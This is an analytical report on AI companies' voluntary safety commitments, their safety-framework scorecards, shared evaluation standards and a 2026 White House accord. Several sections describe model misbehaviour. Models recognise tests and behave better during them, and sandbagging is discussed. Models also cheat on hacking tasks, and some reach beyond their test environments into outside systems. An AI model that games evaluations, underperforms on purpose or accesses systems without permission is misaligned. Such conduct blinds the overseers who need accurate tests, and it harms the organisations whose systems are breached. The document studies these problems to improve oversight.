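METR (2025), a non-profit that studies the dangers of frontier models, reports that 12 of the 20 signatories had published one by March 2025, a month after the deadline. Ten of the 12 were among the original 16, if xAI's draft counts.

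According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the remaining companies had published nothing that qualified: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices.

xAI was late twice. It released a draft in time for the Paris summit and set itself a deadline of 10 May 2025 for the final version. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported that it missed that date too. The company's current framework dates from August 2025, six months after the summit.

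The Midas Project, a watchdog group, judged the documents more strictly than METR did in its list. It found that most of the 16 original signatories had failed to meet some part of the promise, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Meta was among them, even though it had published a framework.

The frameworks' content was a bigger problem than the delays. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

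Those industries have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores are partly to be expected. But Stelling and colleagues also found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. Many companies met the deadline but did not set the checkable thresholds that the Seoul text required.

### The 2026 scorecard

The newest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine developers in six areas, using public documents, a survey of the companies and other evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows each company's grade for safety frameworks, its overall grade and its record on the Seoul promise.

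| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments | Published a framework | Framework grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- | D- |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F | F |
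| Mistral | Yes | No | F | F |

Z.ai and Mistral both promised in the Seoul commitments to publish a framework, but neither had done so 16 months after the deadline. Mistral has signed the EU's code of practice, so it may have given the regulator a framework that the public can't see.

The grades measure how safe the reviewers thought each company's practices were, not whether it kept its promises. A company that promised little and did all of it could still get a failing grade. The Future of Life Institute isn't a neutral organiser, because it has campaigned for a pause in AI development, but it left the grading to the outside experts. The institute could not verify companies' claims about themselves and had to assume that their official reports were true.

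The reviewers found that the frameworks rarely contained numerical thresholds and that OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's safety advisory group. xAI had some numerical thresholds but no procedure connecting them to a decision about release. In the cyberattack example, a company without such a procedure could measure a dangerous result accurately and have no rule about what to do next.

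### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy contained the best-known promise to pause training. The policy required stricter safeguards as models gained more dangerous abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind.

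Anthropic did follow the policy when the burden was manageable. In May 2025 it turned on stricter protections, including software that blocks dangerous questions and answers about biological and chemical weapons. The company says the policy led it to build these protections.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer contains the promise to pause on its own. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

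- **Ambiguous tests.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.
- **Politics.** The federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and had done little about AI safety.
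- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Competition also mattered. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

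The new policy separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The company promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it called "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and to grade its own progress toward them. It also promised to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Outsiders may learn more than they did under the old policy, but there is less they can hold the company to.

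The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers saw the change as a broken promise, and that some had concluded that AI developers' safety commitments were worthless. He also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

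Anthropic's defenders can point out that it changed the rule openly, before reaching the levels where the strictest requirements would have applied. There is no public evidence that it kept training when the old policy required a pause. It also gave its reasons, as the Seoul text requires when a company changes its approach. However, the Seoul promise not to develop a model with intolerable risks has no exception for what competitors do.

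The three reasons are not equally convincing. Unclear tests are a good reason to rewrite the thresholds, but a cautious company could treat an unclear result as a dangerous one, as Anthropic says it did with its existing safeguards. The argument about competition is stronger, because a long pause by one developer gives its rivals a strong reason to free-ride. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. Its promise to stop would have mattered only once stopping became expensive, and the company withdrew the promise as that point approached.

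Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026, and METR's *Published company policies* lists a later version, 3.4. Frequent revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, but anyone checking whether the company followed its policy must first find out which version applied at the time.

### Rivals make their promises conditional too

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the panel accused the companies of moving the goalposts.

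OpenAI's April 2025 framework makes a conditional promise about safeguards. OpenAI can adjust them to account for the risk that another developer's model already creates, but only if it concludes that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise, acknowledges the change publicly and keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

If a rival releases a model that triples a novice's success at breaking into networks and has no safeguards, criminals can use that model, so strict safeguards on OpenAI's equivalent would prevent few attacks. Relaxing them is defensible for one company, but if every developer has a clause allowing this, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them. OpenAI's clause requires it to remain more protective than the rival, which limits this decline but doesn't prevent it.

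Anthropic added its own rule that its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must explicitly approve any decision to go ahead that depends heavily on a comparison with competitors.

By July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing AI development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute noted that all three wanted rivals in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None offered to pause first. Companies would behave this way if they sincerely wanted a pause but expected others to free-ride, or if they wanted credit for supporting a pause they did not expect to happen.

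### Late and missing reports on models

Companies have also argued about when they should publish a report on a new model. The White House text required one for each significant release within its scope but set no deadline. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published a short safety document about three weeks later. Google explained that the first release was experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied the accusation.

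OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. This was probably consistent with the 2023 text, which covered only models more powerful than the company's best. Both disputes were about words that the companies could interpret for themselves. A standard requiring a report on the day any customer could first use a model would have settled them.

The timing of tests matters as well as the timing of reports, because a model can do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of its model had finished only "after some period of broad internal use". This broke no promise, because the White House commitments on testing covered public releases.

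Some companies have become less willing to answer questions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that developers took part less than in 2024, and Stanford CRFM had to collect the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. In 2026, xAI also failed to return the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time since the institute's index began. Neither survey was part of the White House or Seoul commitments, but like those commitments, both depend on companies' willingness to disclose information.

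In April 2026 Meta committed to publishing a description of how it intends its models to behave. It had not done so by June, but two months is too short a time to call the document late or the commitment broken.

### Which promises companies keep

Companies have most often kept the promises that cost them little. All 16 White House signatories described what their models could do, which costs little and helps to sell them, and all 16 joined a forum. Far fewer showed that they had tested for the full list of dangers. But cost does not explain everything, because no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which would cost much less than protecting model weights from spies.

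The White House study can't establish whether companies are more likely to keep promises that outsiders can see, because it gave promises kept in private the same score, zero, as those broken in private.

Evidence is mixed on whether companies promise only what they already do. The early White House signatories fit this pattern, as their practices probably matched the text from the start. The Seoul signatories fit it less well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before they signed or published them at about the same time, but the other seven original signatories on METR's list produced theirs afterwards. Some might have done so anyway because European rules were coming. Still, committing to a specific document by a fixed date probably led several companies to write a framework they did not have before, even if much of what they wrote was vague.

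Promises to stop have the weakest record, since four leading developers weakened them before outsiders could see them tested. Developers do sometimes make large sacrifices for safety. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. It also lost a Pentagon contract after refusing to allow unrestricted military use of its technology. But Anthropic made both decisions itself, and no competitor, customer or regulator could have relied on it to make them.

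## Can competing companies agree on how to test a model?

The promises of 2023 and 2024 were hard to check partly because nobody had settled which tests to use. All 16 White House signatories agreed to look for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, but each chose its own method. Two developers' results are comparable only if the developers agree on at least six things.

### What a common test has to fix

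| What the companies must agree on | In the cyberattack test | Why it changes the result |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | Help for a novice, or hacking by the model alone | A model can be a good tutor and a poor hacker |
| The tasks | Which programs to attack, and whether the tasks are public | A model may have seen published solutions in training |
| Tools and effort | Internet access, hacking software, time, number of attempts | More attempts bring more successes |
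| Safeguards | On, as for customers, or off | A refusal can hide a skill |
| The pass mark | The success rate that counts as dangerous | The same score can lead to a release or a delay |
| The report | Average or best result, settings, known faults | Outsiders can't repeat a test from a single number |

The number of tries a model gets can by itself decide a test's result. If a model has a probability *p* of breaking into a system on each try, and the tries are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 10%, the chance rises from 10% with one try to 65% with ten and over 99% with fifty. Real tries aren't fully independent, because a model that misreads a program once will often misread it again, so the gain is usually smaller. But two developers that allow different numbers of tries could still publish very different figures for equally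 capable models.

Tools matter because a model may use them to avoid doing the task as intended. In December 2025 NIST's testing unit, then called CAISI, described models that had searched the internet for published solutions to hacking exercises. Others had crashed a server by flooding it with traffic instead of exploiting the intended flaw. An automatic scorer could count both as successes. Cutting off internet access would prevent the first kind of cheating, but would also remove a tool that real attackers have.

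Testers need results with the safeguards both on and off. Suppose a model solves 60% of the hacking tasks in a test with its safeguards off and 3% with them on. The first number shows what someone who stole the model could do with it, and the second shows what an ordinary customer could do. If the developer published only the second number, the model would look harmless.

### One model, two scores

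ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle test from the non-profit ARC Prize, shows how much a score can change when only the set-up changes. It gives a model simple two-dimensional games without telling it the rules or the goal, and scores it on how many actions it needs compared with people who played the same games. ARC-AGI-3 isn't a safety evaluation, but developers take the series seriously. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) records that four laboratories reported ARC-AGI scores in their 2025 model cards, the documents that accompany a new model. They adopted this common test without any standard calling for it.

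A model needs software called a harness to play a game. The harness shows the model each new screen, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize used the same simple harness for every developer's models.

In July 2026, OpenAI objected to the official score of 7.8% for its GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game afresh. Once the record of the game grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, as it does in its own products, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

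ARC Prize replied that it avoided settings specific to one provider to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize later began publishing results from both its standard harness and a "provider adapter" that uses the developer's own memory features.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
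| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reported the others in *ARC Prize 2026*, except for Fable 5.2's higher score, which is in ARC Prize's *Results* and evidently comes from an adapted run.

The choice of harness changes the ranking as well as the scores. Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on the standard harness but trails it by about two with the adapter. The amount of reasoning ARC Prize allowed mattered only on the standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the adapter, its score never fell below 96.7%.

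Both numbers are legitimate, but they measure different things. The standard harness shows how models compare under identical conditions, and the adapter shows what a customer can get out of one. Quoting either number without its set-up can mislead readers. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* complained that OpenAI had announced the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) based on the 99.9%. ARC Prize itself said that the result was not proof of AGI.

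The adapted set-up is better for testing how dangerous a model is, because a criminal will turn on any feature that helps. Suppose the companies had agreed to hold back any model that solved more than 80% of a set of hacking tasks, and a model got the same two scores as GPT-6.2 Astra. Its developer could release it under the standard result but would have to delay it under the adapted one.

But a tester often needs the developer's help to find the best settings. OpenAI had a strong incentive to find them for ARC-AGI-3, because a high score is good publicity. A developer has no such incentive on a test where a high score would delay a launch, and outsiders may not notice if it doesn't try hard.

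### Four coalitions

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. It is a non-profit that also admits universities, charities and news organisations. Its 2023 guidance on releasing models contains 22 guidelines, and which ones apply depends on how capable the model is and how the developer will release it. The guidance recommends testing but doesn't supply a test. The digital rights group Access Now resigned from the partnership in 2020, saying it had seen no evidence that membership changed how the companies behaved.

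The Frontier Model Forum is much narrower. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, five days after promising the White House to establish or join such a body. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to Frontier Model Forum news. The forum's job is to identify best practices, support research and help companies share information. Companies can speak more freely in a group this small, but nobody in it represents the people a dangerous model might hurt.

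The Coalition for Secure AI began in July 2024 under OASIS Open, an established standards organisation. Its founders included Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. It works on protecting AI systems from attackers, not on testing what the systems can do. One of its papers explains how a developer can sign a model's files so that a customer can tell whether anybody has tampered with them. Companies agree more easily on security because each protects its own product by following the advice, much as chemical companies protected themselves by reducing accidents at their own plants.

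MLCommons has the most experience getting rivals to take the same test. It grew out of MLPerf, a benchmark from 2018 that measures how fast computers train and run AI models. Chipmakers compete on it because their customers look at the results. MLPerf has a "closed" division, in which everyone runs the same model under the same rules, and an "open" one that allows changes. ARC Prize introduced a similar split eight years later.

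### What one Forum report settles

In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum published *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report on testing for dangerous abilities. It gives members common names for the kinds of test they run and explains what each can show.

In a relative capability assessment, for example, a developer compares a new model with one it has already evaluated. If last year's model solved 40% of a set of biology questions and the developer judged its risk acceptable, a new model that solves 30% probably adds little danger. The developer can then skip months of laboratory trials.

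Comparing a new model with an older one that has already been judged saves a lot of money on small models. But the comparison means little if the old model had a better harness, and any mistake in the earlier judgement carries over. The method is least useful for a company's most powerful new model, which will normally score higher than the last one.

The report leaves each company to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Two companies could adopt that threshold and still disagree about what counts as a basic background, how much help is too much, and which tests would show that a model provides that much help.

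The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a companion report from that June, covers how members choose their thresholds but leaves methods of testing for particular risks to other reports. Members may still have to work out for themselves how to connect the testing methods to the thresholds.

### AILuminate, a test with grades

MLCommons went further and built a complete safety test. It released AILuminate in December 2024 to measure how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer. The test covers twelve hazards in three groups:

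- physical harm: violent crime, sex-related crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons of mass destruction
- other harm: non-violent crime, defamation, hate, intellectual property and privacy
- harm that depends on the setting: sexual content, and specialised advice on matters such as medicine or law

The tester sends the chatbot thousands of written requests designed to draw out such answers. MLCommons wrote about 12,000 for practice and another 12,000 that it keeps hidden, so that a developer can't train a model on the real test. Reading every reply would take people too long, so a set of specially trained AI models decides which replies break MLCommons' written rules.

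The grade depends on how the chatbot compares with a reference, which MLCommons built from small, freely available models. If the reference broke the rules in 2% of its replies, the grades would work like this:

| Grade | Rule | With a reference rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Under 0.1% of replies | Under 0.1% |
| Very good | Less than half the reference rate | 0.1% to 1% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times the reference rate | 1% to 3% |
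| Fair | One and a half to three times | 3% to 6% |
| Poor | More than three times | Over 6% |

No chatbot earned "excellent" in the first results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got "very good", GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1 model got "good", and OLMo, a research model from the Allen Institute for AI, got "poor". Developers have since replaced all of these models, but the results showed that an outside body could grade rival models on one scale.

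AILuminate covers most of the six matters in the first table, including a rough pass mark. But "Good" means about as safe as the reference, which may not be safe enough for a school or a hospital. The original test also sent only one request at a time and included few attempts to trick the chatbot. When MLCommons added common tricks for defeating safeguards in an October 2025 trial, text models' safety scores fell by about 20 percentage points on average.

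AILuminate is also the wrong kind of test for a model that can hack by itself, because a chatbot that declines to write a virus gets full credit whether or not it could have written one. Companies may have found the test easier to accept because it measures how well a product behaves, which a developer can usually improve with more training, and because a bad grade doesn't oblige anyone to delay a launch.

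### What NIST recommends

NIST's guidance covers what AILuminate leaves out, but in less detail. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) sets seven objectives that span a model's life: anticipate misuse, plan for it, prevent theft of the model, measure the risk, manage that risk before release, respond to misuse afterwards, and be open about all of these steps. The second draft, from January 2025, added specific advice on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons after a round of comments, including some from the Frontier Model Forum.

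For the cyberattack test, a developer following this draft would first describe who might misuse the model and how. It would then choose tasks that resemble that attack, and have skilled people try to defeat the safeguards. These steps would help a careful engineer avoid an unrealistic test, but two careful engineers could still design different tests.

AI 800-2, released as a draft in January 2026, covers automated benchmarks, in which software sets the tasks and scores the answers. It divides an evaluation into three stages. The evaluator first decides what to measure and picks a benchmark that measures it, then runs the test, and finally analyses and reports the results. In the second stage, the evaluator has to make the choices that made the two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ, such as which tools to allow and how much computing to use.

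How results are reported matters even when two laboratories use the same method, because chance affects the scores. Suppose a model solves 20 of 40 hacking tasks. If the tasks are a random sample of a larger set, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so a second model that solves 24 may be no better. A developer that published only the scores, 50% and 60%, would suggest a difference it hadn't established.

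The zero draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation is even more general. Its July 2025 outline proposes common terms and a procedure that later standards could fill in for particular uses. For a tool that summarises medical records, verification might show that it meets its agreed error rate, while validation would test whether doctors on a real ward can safely rely on it. The outline doesn't set that error rate, and neither AI 800-1 nor AI 800-2 contains a score that should stop a release.

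### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, tested each other's models. OpenAI ran its own safety tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic ran its own on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company gave the other access through its ordinary programming interface and relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have blocked the tests. They published their findings on the same day in August.

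Anthropic focused on how models behave when they have a chance to do harm. It found that o3 behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help simulated users with tasks such as making drugs or planning attacks. Nearly all the models from both companies sometimes flattered users too much.

OpenAI tested whether models follow the right instructions, resist tricks, invent facts or deceive. The Claude models followed a business's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but they resisted some tricks less well than o3 and o4-mini. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of factual questions, while OpenAI's models answered far more often and made more mistakes.

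That last result is hard to turn into a ranking. Suppose one model declines 70 of 100 questions, answers 20 correctly and gets 10 wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. The cautious model makes fewer errors, but it also gives far fewer correct answers, and the share of its answers that are wrong is only slightly lower, at a third compared with 40%. To rank the two, the companies would have to decide how bad a wrong answer is compared with no answer, which depends on who is asking.

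The two sets of results can't be combined, because each company used tests it had designed around its own models. Anthropic warned that it hadn't attempted an exact comparison and knew its own models better. It also couldn't read o3's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't release, so it had less evidence about why that model acted as it did.

The exercise found faults that the developers could work on, and it showed that rivals can examine each other's products without a regulator. However, it didn't produce a shared test, and the companies remained commercial rivals. WIRED reported that same August that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations.

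### Models that recognise a test

Even if the companies agreed on one fixed method, it might become less accurate the longer they used it, because models can often distinguish tests from real work and may behave differently during tests.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. The figure was 92% for the human comparison group, and guessing would give 50%. Much more capable models have appeared since.

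Recognising a test is a problem if it changes how a model behaves. Anthropic found signs that this may happen when it examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In about 13% of one set of transcripts, the model wrote that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with suspecting a test, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the tester measures a misbehaviour rate of 2%. If the next version recognises 95%, the measured rate drops to 0.5%. The developer could report a fourfold improvement even though the model still behaves just as badly with real users.

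The same problem can affect tests of ability, since a model might do worse on purpose if a high score would lead to restrictions. Specialists call this sandbagging. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warned users of GPT-6.2 Astra to watch for sandbagging. He also thought the model was very good at producing output that AI graders rate highly, which is a concern for any test that uses AI to mark answers, as AILuminate does.

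Testers can make their tasks more realistic, keep them secret, change them often or study what happens inside the model, but all of these make a common standard harder to maintain. A secret test can't be an open specification that anyone can run, and a score from this year's tasks isn't directly comparable with last year's. MLCommons and ARC Prize compromise by publishing some tasks and hiding others. Hiding tasks deals with models that have memorised the answers, but not with models that recognise the style of the questions.

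A standard could instead set the testing procedure and let the tasks vary. It might require testers to report how often the model appeared to recognise the test, and to treat a good result as weak evidence when that rate is high. This would be more complicated than reporting a single score, and companies would still have to agree on what rate counts as high.

### Shared terms, separate limits

Companies have made the most progress on vocabulary. Frontier developers now mean much the same thing by capability thresholds, uplift and safeguards, and the Forum's reports and NIST's drafts use similar terms. Broader terms such as "alignment" still cause confusion. Mowshowitz quoted a benchmark on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% for "alignment", four times the previous best, partly because it asked for permission before acting. He still considered the model "pretty misaligned" because it so often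 failed to do what its users wanted.

Agreement is also growing on what to report. ARC Prize labels its two set-ups. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes three levels of disclosure for tests of biological risk: some information for the public, some only for trusted experts and some for nobody outside the company. Withholding details that might help somebody build a weapon is sensible, but it also gives a company an excuse to hide an embarrassing result. In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks outside testers to disclose their methods, findings and access.

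In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared it to the system security specialists use to rate software flaws. The proposed scale rates jailbreaks by how much ability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. The US Chamber of Commerce had asked NIST for a common severity scale for AI testing a year earlier.

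Companies agree much less on thresholds, the points at which a model needs more testing or stronger safeguards. They come closest in biology, where the Frontier Model Forum reported an "emerging industry consensus" in May 2025. Every Forum member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that setting and evaluating thresholds for them can be challenging.

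This difficulty is partly scientific. Defenders use the same hacking skills as criminals, so a high score on a hacking test doesn't translate directly into harm. But the companies also have different interests, because a strict limit most affects the developer whose model is closest to it. That developer has good reason to argue that the science isn't ready. More research would help with the scientific problem but do little about the conflicting interests.

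The companies have agreed least on what should happen after a bad result. AILuminate only gives a grade. NIST advises developers to manage the risk before release, and the Forum's members each apply their own frameworks. If three developers' models each solved 70% of the hacking tasks in a common test, one developer could delay its model, another could add a filter and the third could release its model as planned, all without breaking a shared rule.

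The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Agreeing on a shared test would carry little antitrust risk, but requiring each other to hold back any model that failed it would carry more.

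## What the White House accord of September 2026 secured

The standards body that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI hope to launch does not exist yet. In the meantime, those three companies, together with Meta, Nvidia and xAI, have signed a one-page accord with President Trump. The companies promise to control their models' dangers and to let outsiders check the controls.

### How the accord came about

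On 2 June 2026, 17 months after revoking Biden's AI order, Trump signed his own, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The order created a voluntary government review of the most capable models before release. National security agencies could get early access to the models best at hacking but had no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

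Talks about voluntary release standards continued through July. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House on 4 August, and that the meeting produced a voluntary framework. The government did not publish the text. On 9 September a coalition of advocates wrote to Trump asking him to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

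Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that, over the same summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, and that Anthropic alone reported four cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

The accord took about a week to put together. At a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in late September, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, and the idea came out of their conversation. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the companies' next meeting with Trump, a White House lunch on 29 September, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support among the guests. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, based this account on reports in Semafor and Politico. Two of Politico's sources said that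 Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

A week left no time for public comments, whereas NIST received about 400 sets of them while writing its AI framework. Because a signatory wrote the draft, the companies could hardly complain later that it was unworkable. But people outside the industry and the administration had little chance to ask for anything stronger.

The accord also makes each company responsible for examining its own models, a task the June order assigned to government staff. Each company pays an outsider to check that it has done so properly.

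### Who signed and who did not

Dario Amodei signed the accord for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Trump also signed it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed, and it is unclear why. Both companies had signed the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU's code of practice, so they don't refuse such documents on principle. They may have objected to something in the text, or wanted more than a few days to think about it.

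The absence of Microsoft and Amazon is a practical loss, because a voluntary scheme needs someone to turn away products that don't meet its standards. The two companies could have done that for AI, since they run the two largest cloud businesses, through which many customers use other developers' models.

Mistral, Cohere and the leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, are also outside the accord. Zuckerberg described it as open to the whole industry, but it still had only the same six signatories when officials met them again in December.

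### The four commitments

The administration calls the document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but its heading is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of it. The document describes four "layers of controls and audits".

**Internal controls.** Each company promises to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as areas to watch. Each company must also ensure that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

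The accord covers training, whereas the testing promises in the 2023 White House commitments covered only public releases. This is an improvement because the models that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 were still under test. The promise about hacking is easier to judge than the rest because it describes a result. Outsiders can't tell whether a company's controls are "robust", but they know the controls failed if one of its models gets into a hospital's network.

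The promise to monitor abilities is weaker because it sets no limit, so a company can release a model after a bad result, as it could under the 2023 promises on testing.

The accord requires each company to "empower" an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any faults, but it does not give the team any power to stop a training run or a release. On the day of the signing, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI evidently had staff who saw the danger but lacked the power to make executives act on it.

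Each company must have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what the controls are meant to do, so the assessor need not ask whether the company's limits are sensible. The same is true of the audits Google proposed in June.

**An independent board committee** receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and must ensure that management fixes the problems they find. This could matter more than the other three commitments because directors, unlike a safety team, can usually dismiss a chief executive. But its effect depends on the company. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace its directors. OpenAI's board has had a safety and security committee since 2024, yet executives still overrode the warnings that the Times described.

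The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. This is the only part of the accord that could produce shared practices, because the four commitments let each company design its own controls, choose its own auditor and decide what counts as a problem.

As Rugaber and colleagues noted, the companies were already doing some of this or had promised to. All six had published safety frameworks that describe internal controls of some kind. The accord mainly adds an outside check on those controls and a duty to report to directors.

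### Who counts as an independent auditor

The accord's largest gap is that it does not define who is qualified to carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, pointed this out but otherwise welcomed the accord (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

Schellman sells accredited AI audits, as the article discloses. Rules on qualifications would probably bring it business and might exclude rivals without accreditation, including some of the research groups that know most about testing frontier models. That is a reason to be careful with the article's proposed remedies, but the gap is easy to confirm from the accord's text.

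Developers could keep their promise under the accord with very different audits. One could give an evaluator two months with a version of its model that has no safeguards, and pay skilled hackers to help. Another could give a firm two weeks to confirm that the cyberattack test in the developer's manual had taken place. Desai warned that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system.

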